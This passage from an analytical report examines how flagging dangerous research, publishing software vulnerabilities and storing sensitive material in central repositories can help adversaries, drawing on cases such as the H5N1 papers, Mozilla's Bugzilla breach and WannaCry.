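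Kawaoka's paper is a somewhat cleaner comparison because he did not speak publicly about his research until 25 January 2012, after five weeks of open argument about whether journals should print it. Any public attention the paper received before then came from the review or from its association with Fouchier's. Influenza specialists would have read it anyway when *Nature* published it, but without the review, few other people would have known in advance that it contained something a government wanted to remove.

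An adversary probably learned more from the review than from Fouchier. A scientist who calls his own work frightening has an obvious motive for doing so, whereas the board's members had read both papers and were risking a quarrel with their own profession. They also identified the methods as the part worth having. Lewis and colleagues conclude that late attempts at secrecy can be counterproductive for this reason, and add that a public quarrel rewards researchers who want notoriety or citations.

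However, the review also seems to have led to weaker claims about the virus. At a public panel on 29 February, Fouchier said that his virus spread poorly and that ferrets which caught it through the air did not die. Sandman argues that Fouchier exaggerated the danger when he wanted attention and played it down when it threatened publication. Fouchier said the press had misquoted him. One board member, Michael Imperiale, said that the paper had led the board to believe airborne infection was lethal, but the original manuscript is confidential, so outsiders can't check. An adversary who followed the whole affair would have ended up thinking the virus less dangerous than the September articles suggested. But nearly all the board members who commented were as worried as before, because their concern did not depend on how many ferrets died.

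### Botulinum toxin "H"

In 2013, researchers themselves flagged the danger of publishing the genetic sequence of a supposedly new botulinum toxin, and withheld it. The journal agreed to leave the sequence out because no antitoxin yet existed. But that was also a reason to share the sequence, since anyone trying to develop an antitoxin would want it.

This arrangement reduced the data hazard but not the attention hazard. Readers could not copy the sequence, but they learned that somebody had found a poison with no known treatment, and a published commentary explained why it was too dangerous to describe in full. The other laboratories whose later tests contradicted the claim about antitoxins also disputed how different the sequence was. A mistaken flag is likely to last longest when it keeps outsiders from the data they need to correct it.

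Lewis and colleagues think that at least limited disclosure would probably have been better. In their view, the worst plausible outcome was a new terrorist weapon rather than a global catastrophe, because even states had struggled to spread highly lethal toxins over a wide area. A commentary on the later tests, which they also quote, called it unethical to hold up rival researchers for personal, professional or commercial reasons. This is a problem for any system of flags, because scientists who withhold data for safety also keep a lead over their competitors, and outsiders may be unable to tell which motive mattered.

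### Mousepox

In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations published a paper on an altered mousepox virus that killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary virus. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the result suggested that someone might be able to make a form of smallpox that the vaccine would not stop.

The argument about publication began only after the paper was out. The Australian government thought publication was safer, mainly because another laboratory might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it could do. Some experts also thought the paper had helped defenders. It showed that a stock of vaccine might not be enough, and it prompted work on drugs against smallpox. Critics replied that information on how to manipulate a virus that kills 30 percent of the people it infects could only endanger society.

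These two benefits required different amounts of information. Drug developers needed to know only that the vaccine might fail, which could have been said in one sentence. Other laboratories could avoid the accident only if they knew which kind of change to avoid, which an adversary would also want to know. The case for printing the details therefore rests mainly on the risk of accidents. This risk may have been real, since stories circulated of researchers who had quietly destroyed virus stocks after a worrying result, but such stories are hard to verify. Lewis and colleagues say that warning defenders needs a stronger justification here than for the botulinum toxin, because a vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation.

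People disagreed about whether an earlier review would have caught the problem. Another group at the same institution said the result was predictable and the researchers should not have attempted the work. If so, a reviewer could have stopped the work at the proposal stage, before there were any results to withhold. But Lewis and colleagues accept that researchers often cannot foresee a hazard, so a single review at the start will miss some hazards.

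### How RAND stages and scores its reviews

The framework that Atanda and colleagues published for RAND in 2025 deals with this by reviewing each project three times. The lead researcher submits a short form with the proposal, which usually takes less than half an hour to fill in. The first question is whether the project is likely to create or amplify an information hazard, and a researcher who answers "no" can skip the other hazard questions. If managers approve the project, the team completes a second form of 16 questions within eight weeks of starting and no later than the project's midpoint. The team repeats both forms at the end, before publication, to catch anything unexpected.

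Eight questions on the second form count towards the score, four about the likelihood of harm and four about its consequences. Answers run from 1 to 5, where a likelihood of 1 means "almost no chance" and a consequence of 5 means a catastrophe. The team averages each set of answers, adjusts the averages to fit a five-by-five grid, and uses the grid to assign the project to a risk group. For example, a project with a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 falls into the intermediate group.

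| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Go ahead without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Go ahead, but publish without hazardous parts such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Go ahead, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

Managers treat the grid as one piece of evidence, weigh the benefits separately, and can call in a board of internal and external experts. Atanda and colleagues warn that the grid is least reliable for rare disasters. It puts a 0.01 percent chance and a 1 percent chance in the same band, though at equal severity the expected harm is a hundred times greater at 1 percent. This is a serious weakness in biology, where the worst outcomes are very unlikely and very severe.

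A framework like this should reduce the attention hazard, because a few people discuss the research before a journal or conference audience is involved. If an institution decides early to leave out a method, the paper can appear without a public quarrel. But the final assessment comes at the end of the project, and scientists often present their results before then, as Fouchier may have done in Malta. Specialists may also notice that a method is missing, and participants at the Geneva meeting thought specialists could fill such a gap when the techniques were familiar.

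Early review also creates repositories of flagged work. The framework suggests that institutions keep internal logs of the projects they assess, what they decide and why. One expert the team consulted warned that information is very difficult to control once it goes to the government, even on a need-to-know basis.

It is still unknown whether the method works. Atanda and colleagues tried their questions in a tabletop exercise and on existing RAND projects, but they do not report how well the scores identified real hazards. They designed the forms for RAND's own research and say that laboratories would probably need something more. Reviewers may also disagree for reasons largely unrelated to the work. According to the National Academies, when Microsoft and the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience submitted a report for a hazard review, the most cautious reviewers tended to have the most influence,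 because the process removed information until everyone was satisfied.

### American policy in 2025 and 2026

The American government has also tried to review research earlier. On 29 March 2012, as the advisory board met to reconsider the H5N1 papers, the government issued a policy requiring regular review of the research it funded on certain dangerous pathogens. Later policies extended this approach, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the most recent one.

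The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* told agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. It also called for a public source of information about the research that institutions reported under that policy, including projects the government had stopped, as long as this did not compromise national security. Taxpayers and people who live near a laboratory have a reasonable interest in such a public list of flagged work, because it would help them learn what the laboratory does.

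Two days later, NIH stopped accepting new applications for such research (NIH, *Implementation Update*, 2025). In June, it gave the institutions it funded until the end of the month to search their own projects for work the agency had missed (NIH, 2025). These flags came at an intermediate stage, after the projects had passed peer review and received money but before many had produced their main results.

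By July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and other diseases, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. It objected that most of these used common techniques to study how the bacterium already resists drugs or evades the immune system. People within NIH also disagreed about which projects belonged on the list. In a statement on X, reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the agency said that staff at its infectious-disease institute had "inappropriately" decided which projects met the definition and shortened the list. Matthew Memoli, the agency's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list. Treatment Action Group, citing the *Washington Post*, says that this added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's reviewers considered safe.

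Much of the list became known outside the government, though apparently not through an official register. *Science* obtained a letter from Memoli to the White House that listed 172 more awards for possible suspension. Treatment Action Group was able to identify which part of the definition NIH had applied to 12 of the suspended awards. It also counted more tuberculosis awards than the press did, which suggests that outsiders were piecing the list together themselves.

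If Treatment Action Group is right about the tuberculosis studies, an adversary gained little from the list, which was closer to the broad list in the search model than to the narrow one. The public argument made the list slightly more useful by showing which entries the agency's experts had rejected. Removing 12 harmless projects from a list of 40 raises its precision by about 40 percent. Most of the harm fell on the researchers, who lost their funding and gained a public reputation for dangerous work.

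The government missed the order's deadline of early September 2025 for the new policy. Reason (2025) reported that critics of gain-of-function research were disappointed by the delay and feared that the administration would not impose meaningful restrictions. The policy, with its funding ban and central review, came out on 20 July 2026. The U.S. Government describes it as a change from a "list-based" to a "risk-based" approach. This change could make flags more informative to an adversary, because a flag would reveal what an expert thought of a particular experiment rather than just that a pathogen is on a published list.

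The policy is more cautious about publicity than the order was. The central body must keep sensitive details out of its annual report, and agencies must treat institutions' reports of privately funded work as business secrets where appropriate. The body may audit up to a quarter of the attestations that a project is not dangerous, to catch researchers who fail to flag their own work. Researchers who discover partway through that their work may meet the definition must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours, so agencies should learn of some unexpected results before anyone writes a paper about them.

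It is hard to predict how many projects the policy will flag. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, as saying that agencies could apply it in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that the agency had already flagged stayed on hold until NIH set its own rules, so some had been waiting for a year. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026, according to CIDRAP.

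Early flags can also become public through channels unrelated to this policy. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that NIH now requires local biosafety committees, which review risky experiments at universities and companies, to publish their meeting minutes. Private discussions can surface later too. In 2016 NIH managers flagged a set of proposed coronavirus experiments for an internal committee. The committee's emails eventually reached the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, whose article *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* described the reviewers' concerns.

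## Public vulnerability lists and the race to exploit them

It is hard to tell whether a flagged biology paper ever helped an adversary, because almost nobody sees attempts to misuse it. Attacks on software are much easier to count, since they leave traces on the computers they reach. Software therefore offers the best evidence of what adversaries do after someone publicly flags a danger.

### From private report to public list

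A vulnerability usually starts as a programming mistake that nobody catches in testing. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds it tells the software's maker privately, and the maker writes a fix, called a patch. The maker or the researcher then publishes a description, and an authorised organisation gives the flaw a public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifier. Users install the patch at different times, and some never do.

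Some flaws later enter a much shorter catalogue of those that attackers are known to have exploited. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps one such catalogue, and the security company VulnCheck keeps a longer one. An attacker who already knows from a flaw's identifier that it exists can learn from a catalogue entry that somebody has made an attack on it work.

### Why a repair is also a flag

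A patch replaces faulty code with corrected code, so anyone with both versions can compare them to see where the flaw was and often what was wrong. Attackers can use what they learn against everyone who still has the old version. The software's maker can describe the patch vaguely, as Mozilla does for Firefox, but still has to give users the new code.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure*, tried to measure the effect of disclosure on attacks using records from 14 honeypots, decoy computers that have no legitimate users. They picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and matched traffic reaching the decoys to known attacks on those flaws. On average, the first attack came 16 days after a flaw was announced with a patch and 40 days after one was announced without a patch.

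The researchers conclude that patches help attackers build their tools faster. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Attackers tried to exploit only 44 of the 328 flaws, and the decoys recorded traffic for 58 days spread over 14 months. Makers may also release patches sooner for the flaws that are easiest to attack.

### Attacks before and after disclosure

Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, used records that the antivirus company Symantec had collected from 11 million computers. They searched older download records for malicious files that Symantec had linked to known flaws. For 18 flaws, the files were circulating before anyone disclosed the flaw. These attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and for 15 of the flaws they reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

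The size of this increase is unreliable, because the researchers counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards. Their method also missed malicious files that changed form from one victim to the next, so they probably undercounted the early attacks. It is easier to believe that attacks increased, because the number of different malicious files also jumped after disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras attribute that jump mainly to criminals reusing exploits already known to work. However, attackers had a working exploit for all 18 flaws before disclosure, which is not true of most flaws.

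Attackers may also speed up when they expect a disclosure. Somebody sent the same malicious file to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw it used was disclosed, and before the 2011 break-in at the security company RSA became public. An exploit loses value once a patch is available, so its owner has a reason to use it before then. A simple comparison of attacks before and after disclosure counts this rush as part of the normal level of attacks.

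Arora and colleagues used flaws that were still secret as a control group for flaws that became public. They report that publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks a day on each decoy, and that patching an already public flaw removed 0.48. But their table seems to contain a sign error. Attacks on public, unpatched flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28 between two periods in January 2003, and the table lists this as a rise of 1.96. With the sign corrected, the effect of publishing shrinks to about 0.25 attacks a day and the effect of patching disappears. Their regressions also conflict on patching. Patches for public flaws are associated with more attacks in one regression, and with fewer in another that allows for the time since publication.

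*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares full disclosure, in which the finder publishes everything immediately, even if no patch exists, with limited disclosure. Under full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more targets, and the risk of a first attack rose. According to a seminar summary from Temple University, though, the total volume of attacks did not change. Attackers started earlier, attacked more intensely and stopped sooner. If this is right, a public flag mostly changes when attacks happen, and the damage depends on how many people have installed a patch by then.

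### Whether a "known exploited" listing attracts attackers

A public catalogue of exploited flaws gives attackers a precise list of targets, so listing a flaw might draw more attacks to it. No study seems to have isolated this effect. Comparing attacks before and after a listing is misleading because flaws are listed when they are already under attack.

Suppose that attacks on a flaw double every week, from 10 to 20 to 40, and that CISA lists it after the third week. If the attacks keep doubling, the next three weeks bring 80, 160 and 320. That is eight times as many as in the three weeks before the listing, even though the listing had no effect. If CISA had listed the flaw just as attackers were losing interest, the same comparison would suggest that listings protect people. Exploitation dates can also be misleading. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, warns that its dates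 show when a catalogue first listed a flaw, not when attacks began.

A better study would compare flaws under similar attack that one catalogue lists and another omits. Baines's *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (2026) describes such flaws in OpenEMR, a free medical records system. On 8 November 2026, VulnCheck issued identifiers for a batch of OpenEMR flaws. The company set up decoy copies of the software, and attackers were exploiting five of the new flaws within 24 hours. By 27 November the decoys had recorded 1,053 attacks from 12 internet addresses. None of OpenEMR's flaws was in CISA's catalogue.

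The attackers clearly did not need a CISA listing. It is unclear whether they needed the identifiers, because no decoys were in place before publication to show whether the attacks had already begun. VulnCheck also sells information about exploits, so it has an interest in showing that attackers move fast.

### More than 100,000 flaws in a year

The number of vulnerabilities publicly listed each year has roughly doubled since 2025. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new identifiers for the year by 13 November 2026. Another count was 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Computer Weekly had reported a February forecast of about 60,000 for 2026, with a 10 percent chance of more than 118,000.

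Researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI, according to VulnCheck, as reported in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026). *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (APNIC, 2026) also mentions less alarming causes of the increase, including organisations clearing their backlogs and more advisories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Some identifiers do not mark real vulnerabilities. *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (jericho.blog, 2026) explains that the Linux kernel team assigns them liberally because "any bug could be a security bug".

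VulnCheck says that the share of flaws attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, or 1,363 flaws so far in 2026. If the share stayed the same while the number of published flaws doubled, the number of exploited flaws would also have doubled. Other counts show slower growth. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds per month. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that Cisco's researchers found that additions to CISA's catalogue rose by 37 percent in a year while published flaws rose by 105 percent.

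All three sources report that attackers are exploiting more flaws than before, but they disagree on whether exploitation has kept pace with publication. The share of published flaws that attackers exploit is a poor measure. Zero Day Clock does not calculate it, partly because more organisations can now issue identifiers, which increases the number of records without making software less safe. Flaws published in October or November also lower the share, because attackers have had little time to exploit them.

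### Whether the volume dilutes attention

Attackers don't have to read the list at random, so the extra flaws don't dilute their attention as they would in the search model. Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) reports that the share of flaws rated critical has roughly halved as the total has grown. If the total doubles while the critical share halves, an attacker who looks only at critical flaws has about as many to read as before.

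This sorting can remove most of the flaws on a list. By Cisco's count, Microsoft published about 100 flaws a month before June 2026 and 1,415 in October. Only 85 of the October flaws were critical, and attackers had exploited one. An attacker can also look for flaws in systems reachable from the internet, or for flaws with a published exploit.

Published exploits have become a less reliable sign, however. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's staff had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, compared with just over 20,000 in all of 2025. Attackers and defenders both waste time on fake exploits written by AI, which now commonly follow the announcement of a prominent flaw, and on entries that contain no exploit code. Missing code is the most common reason the staff reject an entry on GitHub.

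The volume of listed flaws probably hurts defenders more than attackers overall, because a defender has to consider every flaw in the software they run, while an attacker needs only one that works. Speaking about 2025, when half as many flaws were listed, Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck told CyberScoop that "Defenders don't know what to pay attention to".

### How fast attackers move

Estimates of the time between disclosure and attack vary widely. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers figures from the security company Rapid7 for the third quarter of 2026. Analytics Drift's *AI Made Cyberattacks Faster Than Patches. Mandiant’s Data Proves It* covers investigations by Google's Mandiant team in 2025. Cornelißen gives figures from VulnCheck and CrowdStrike.

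| Company | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | Median time from publication to exploitation | 120 days in 2025, 80 in the first half of 2026 |
| Rapid7 | Share of exploitation starting within a week of disclosure | 71% |
| CrowdStrike | Share of attacks with a public exploit that started within 48 hours of its release | 88% |
| Mandiant | Mean time to exploit, negative if attacks come before the patch | −7 days |

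VulnCheck and Rapid7 can't be describing the same set of flaws, because if 71 percent of exploitation started in under a week, the median would be under a week too. A few flaws that attackers exploited long before a patch could pull Mandiant's mean below zero, so the negative mean doesn't show that most attacks come before a patch.

The fall in VulnCheck's median suggests that attackers are getting faster, but part of the fall may come from the sharp rise in new flaws. If the company counts flaws by when they were exploited, having more new flaws lowers the typical age of an exploited flaw even if attackers work at the same speed.

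None of these measures shows how long it takes to write an exploit, which is what AI would most directly change. Google's researchers say only that it is "possible" that attackers find it more efficient to have AI compare versions, patches and announcements than to look for unknown flaws. They attribute the rise in exploitation in 2026 mainly to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws that were already public. Greig describes one such flaw, which an AI agent had discovered in software from the company BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups joined within a week.

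This fits the idea that AI makes patches and announcements more useful to attackers, although before AI, skilled people could also exploit a flaw in four days. In July, a VulnCheck researcher thought AI was still helping people find flaws more than it was helping attackers exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

### When disclosure helps defenders more

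The basic case for publishing flaws is that defenders cannot repair what they do not know about. In Bilge and Dumitras's study, the average secret attack lasted 312 days, during which victims had no patch to install and no antivirus signature to warn them. Publicity also puts pressure on software makers. Arora and colleagues cite an earlier study by Arora and others that found makers released patches sooner when a flaw became public early.

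Whether this outweighs the extra attacks depends largely on how quickly people install patches. Suppose attackers are secretly using a flaw, and that it would stay secret for D more days until a new version of the software happened to remove it. Disclosure multiplies the number of attacks by M, and the average computer then goes T days without a patch. If attacks hit computers at random and continue at a steady rate, disclosure leads to fewer successful attacks when:

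M × T < D

If D is 312 days and attacks rise tenfold, disclosure is better as long as the average computer is patched within 31 days. If attacks rise a hundredfold, the limit is about 3 days. Every day between disclosure and the patch's release counts towards T, which is why coordinated disclosure delays publication until a patch is ready. A maker can abuse that delay, so the finder usually needs to set a deadline. A theoretical paper by Arora and others similarly found that neither secrecy nor instant disclosure was the best policy.

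If nobody is attacking the flaw yet, disclosure causes attacks that would not otherwise have happened so soon, and its benefit depends on how likely someone else is to find the flaw. AI makes it more likely that someone else will. The Next Web reports that a criminal group used an AI model to find an unknown flaw and planned to exploit it on a large scale, but Google discovered the plan and alerted the product's maker.

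Critics of disclosure doubt that finding flaws makes software much safer. Eric Rescorla argued in 2004 that the improvement in quality was too small to justify telling attackers about the flaws. His argument is strongest if software contains so many flaws that removing a few thousand makes little difference. Cisco's researchers expect the current surge to level off once AI has worked through old code, which would weaken his argument. The 2026 counts show no sign of levelling off.

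Installing patches quickly is hard when there are so many. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* identifies human capacity as the bottleneck, since people still have to verify and fix the flaws AI finds. A catalogue of exploited flaws helps by showing defenders where to start. In June 2026 CISA told American federal agencies to set repair deadlines according to whether a system is reachable from the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers could automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. In the worst cases, agencies have three days and must also check whether someone has already broken in. Hospitals and small businesses don't have to meet these deadlines, and many would struggle to do so.

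Since 26 October 2026 the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public. More than 90 percent of the reports they received in recent years were below high severity, and they hope more people will help assess the reports and repair the flaws. Attackers can read these reports before a patch exists, though they gain little from a minor flaw. The larger risk may be that the policy exposes serious flaws, which the developers still handle privately. If every minor security repair has a public report, a repair without one may stand out, as changes linked to closed bug reports did in Firefox.

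## Why a single repository attracts theft and leaks

Most flaws on public vulnerability lists already have a patch. Software makers and governments also keep private collections of unpatched flaws, which would be more useful to an attacker because they can still be exploited and the victims don't know about them. Other private collections contain weapons designs or describe the weak points of factories. An institution that keeps such material in one place can guard it more carefully, but a thief then needs only one successful break-in to get all of it.

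### One store or ten

Suppose an institution keeps 1,000 dangerous items in one store. The store has a 2 percent chance of a breach each year, and a breach exposes everything. The institution loses an average of 20 items a year, but it loses nothing in most years and all 1,000 in about one year out of fifty.

Suppose it spreads the items over ten stores of 100, each with weaker guards and a 5 percent chance of a breach each year. The average loss rises to 50 items a year, and the yearly chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. But if the stores fail independently, the chance of losing everything in the same year is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion.

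The single large store loses fewer items on average than the small stores combined only while its yearly risk of a break-in stays below 5 percent, and its size may push the risk above that. Suppose a serious break-in attempt has a 2 percent chance of succeeding at the large store and a 5 percent chance at a small one, and every store faces one attempt a year. An attempt on the large store yields 20 items on average and an attempt on a small one yields 5, so a thief should prefer the large store despite its better guards. If it attracts three attempts a year, its yearly risk rises to 1 − 0.98^3, or about 5.9 percent, and it loses more items on average than the small stores combined.

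Some items are harmful only in combination, such as a map of a building and the schedule of its guards. A thief who breaks into the single well-guarded store gets both, and the yearly risk of that is 2 percent. If the items are in different stores among the ten badly guarded ones, the thief has to break into two stores, and the risk of losing both items in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent, which is one-eighth of the risk with the single store.

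That result depends on the stores failing independently. Suppose each small store still has a 5 percent risk in total, including a 1 percent chance each year that a flaw in shared software opens them all at once. The average loss stays the same, but most of the protection against the worst outcomes disappears.

| | One store | Ten independent stores | Ten stores with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
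| Average number of items lost a year | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Chance of losing something | 2% | 40% | 34% |
| Chance of losing everything | 2% | 1 in 10 trillion | 1% |
| Chance of losing both halves of a pair kept in different small stores | 2% | 0.25% | 1.2% |

Institutions often share flaws because they buy or copy the same software. In 2014 the security company Check Point found a flaw in Bugzilla, a program that Mozilla and other organisations use to track bugs. The flaw let Check Point create accounts with Mozilla email addresses, and these accounts automatically received some staff privileges. In a statement to Krebs on Security (2014), Mozilla said that the accounts could not have opened its security reports, but that other organisations' installations might in theory have exposed theirs.

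### Stolen bug reports at Mozilla and Microsoft

According to Mozilla's *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015), an attacker had been reading Mozilla's closed security reports using the password of a user with special access. The user had apparently used the same password on another website that was breached. Mozilla confirmed that the attacker had access from September 2014, and saw some signs of access a year before that.

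Bugzilla logs who opens each report, so Mozilla could list exactly what the attacker had seen. Of the 185 private reports, 110 were private for reasons unrelated to software security, 22 described minor flaws and 53 described severe ones. Mozilla had already repaired 43 of the severe flaws in the released version of Firefox before the attacker read about them. Someone could have used the other 10, about 5 percent of the stolen reports, for a serious attack. Mozilla repaired seven of these within 36 days of the theft, but the other three remained unrepaired for 131, 157 and 335 days.

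Someone used one of the 10 vulnerabilities to collect private data from Firefox users who visited a Russian news site, and Mozilla believed the attack used information from the stolen report. It had no evidence that anyone had exploited the other nine. Mozilla then required privileged users to log in with two-factor authentication, reduced what each of them could see, and monitored their activity more closely.

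The fast repairs limited the damage as much as any access control could have. The average number of usable flaws in a database equals the rate at which new ones arrive multiplied by the average time they stay unrepaired. If 10 severe reports arrive each month, a thief finds about 10 usable flaws when repairs take a month and about 5 when they take two weeks. Preventing flaws also lowers this number. In *On the Right Fix, and Why the Bugzilla Breach Made Me Proud*, Mozilla engineer bholley (2016) says the breach did less harm because an earlier project had removed a whole class of security bugs from Firefox.

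Microsoft handled a similar breach differently. Five former employees interviewed for Reuters' *Microsoft responded quietly after detecting secret database hack* (2017) said that skilled hackers had broken into the company's bug database, which described critical, unrepaired flaws in Windows and other widely used software. They said that little more than a password protected it. Microsoft discovered the breach in early 2013. Its public statement that February mentioned a small number of infected computers but not the database.

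Microsoft checked whether the hackers had used the stolen reports by comparing the dates of later attacks on other organisations with the dates when each flaw entered the database and when the company patched it. Attackers had used flaws from the database, but Microsoft concluded that they could have learned of them elsewhere. Three of the five former employees thought there was too little data to be sure. Microsoft had relied on automatic crash reports to date the attacks, but the best attacks don't crash anything, and the most sensitive computers are the least likely to send such reports.

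The former employees thought Microsoft had probably fixed the flaws within months. Nobody outside the company knows how many flaws the thieves could have used, whereas Mozilla's users got an exact count.

Reuters knew of only these two breaches of a large software company's bug database. Two is too few to estimate a yearly risk, particularly since one of them stayed secret for more than four years and came out only because former employees talked.

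### The American chemical-facility tool

Facilities with dangerous chemicals used the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system run by CISA, to report what they had, in what quantities and in what containers. For high-risk facilities, the tool also held assessments of their weak points and descriptions of their alarms and barriers. This information was most dangerous in combination, because a burglar could use it to learn both what was worth stealing at a site and how to get in.

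Between 23 and 26 January 2024, an intruder exploited a flaw in Ivanti software to get into a device connected to the tool. The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* reports that CISA had encrypted all the data and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach. CISA found no evidence that anyone had taken data or got beyond the Ivanti device. It still warned the facilities, and treated the intrusion as a "major incident" under federal law because of how many people's information had been at risk.

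Some of those people were employees and visitors whose names the facilities had submitted between December 2015 and July 2023 for checks against terrorism records. CISA could not write to them because it had never collected their addresses. Storing less about each person reduced what a thief could take but also made the victims harder to warn.

Congress had let the chemical-security programme's legal authority lapse in July 2023, six months before the intrusion. The tool still contained the programme's records, so they remained at risk of theft after much of the reason for keeping them had gone. CISA runs the American catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and had warned other organisations about attacks on Ivanti products, so even expert knowledge of a threat is not enough to protect a repository from it.

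### The Shadow Brokers and WannaCry

The most damaging known leak of this kind came from the National Security Agency, the American government's electronic spying service. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's hacking tools. How the group got them has never become public. In April 2017 the group released a working exploit for a Windows flaw that the agency had kept secret for years to use in its own operations.

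Microsoft had issued a patch in March, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed it. On 12 May somebody used the exploit to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted files and demanded payment to unlock them. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea. In June attackers used the NSA's tools again to spread NotPetya, malware that Silicon UK also describes as widely disruptive.

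The reports stolen from Mozilla described flaws, and a thief still had to write an exploit for each one. The NSA's collection contained finished exploits, which left a thief much less work. A repository of dangerous research similarly becomes more attractive to thieves when its compilers add tested methods or explain how to overcome the difficulties.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the loss to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the American military, and blamed the hoarding of vulnerabilities for the harm to civilians. The comparison leaves out that the NSA still had its exploits after the theft. A government that loses a missile knows it at once, but it may not notice that someone has copied a file. Smith's criticism was also awkward for Microsoft, because a breach four years earlier had exposed its own information about unrepaired flaws, and it had not told its customers.

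The NSA surely had better security than most universities or companies, so its failure is a reason to doubt very low estimates of risk for any collection that a foreign state badly wants. The failure doesn't show that central storage is a mistake, since a badly guarded collection might have leaked sooner.

### Publication by mistake

A repository can also fail when its owners publish the contents themselves. In March 2006 the American government began posting online the documents its forces had captured in Iraq. Republicans in Congress had pressed for the website, hoping the public would find evidence about Saddam Hussein's weapons that officials had missed. The collection was far too large for officials to read carefully, and most of it was in Arabic.

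About a dozen of the documents came from Iraq's nuclear research before the 1991 Gulf War. Weapons experts said they contained details of bomb design that were not otherwise public. Officials at the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, complained privately to American diplomats. The government closed the site on 2 November, after the *New York Times* asked about it. An American intelligence official told the newspaper that the documents might help a state making a serious effort to build a bomb, but probably not a terrorist group.

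In the spring, UN weapons inspectors had complained that the site included a document on nerve agents. Officials removed it but kept the site running. Each batch gave reviewers another chance to make a mistake. If reviewers correctly handle 99.9 percent of sensitive documents and the archive contains 1,000 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent.

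In May 2009 President Obama sent Congress a draft list of US civilian nuclear sites, which the United States had agreed to give the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Government Printing Office, which publishes congressional documents, then posted all 266 pages on its website. They covered hundreds of sites and included a map showing where a plant in Tennessee stored highly enriched uranium.

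The Federation of American Scientists drew attention to the document in early June, and the printing office removed it the next day. Officials said that the list contained no classified information and that much of it was already public. But nobody had previously collected it in one document, and its pages were marked "highly confidential", the international agency's own marking, which had no legal force in the United States. Congress's auditors later found that several departments had helped to prepare the list and none had taken responsibility for protecting it.

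Encryption and login checks would not have helped in either case, because nobody stole anything. The Iraqi archive needed slower publication, and the list of nuclear sites needed one office with the duty to stop it from being printed.

### Europe's reporting platform

Some laws now require companies to report unrepaired flaws to a single place. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of software and connected devices. A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller report. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. These duties began on 11 September 2026.

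The manufacturer files the report on a single online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report normally goes to ENISA and a national computer security incident response team at the same time, usually the team in the country where the manufacturer makes its security decisions. That team then passes the report to its counterparts in every member state where the product is on sale.

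A central platform can still produce many copies. A report about a product sold throughout the EU may reach 27 national teams as well as ENISA. If each of these 28 organisations had an independent 1 percent chance of exposing its reports in a given year, there would be about a 25 percent chance that at least one of them did.

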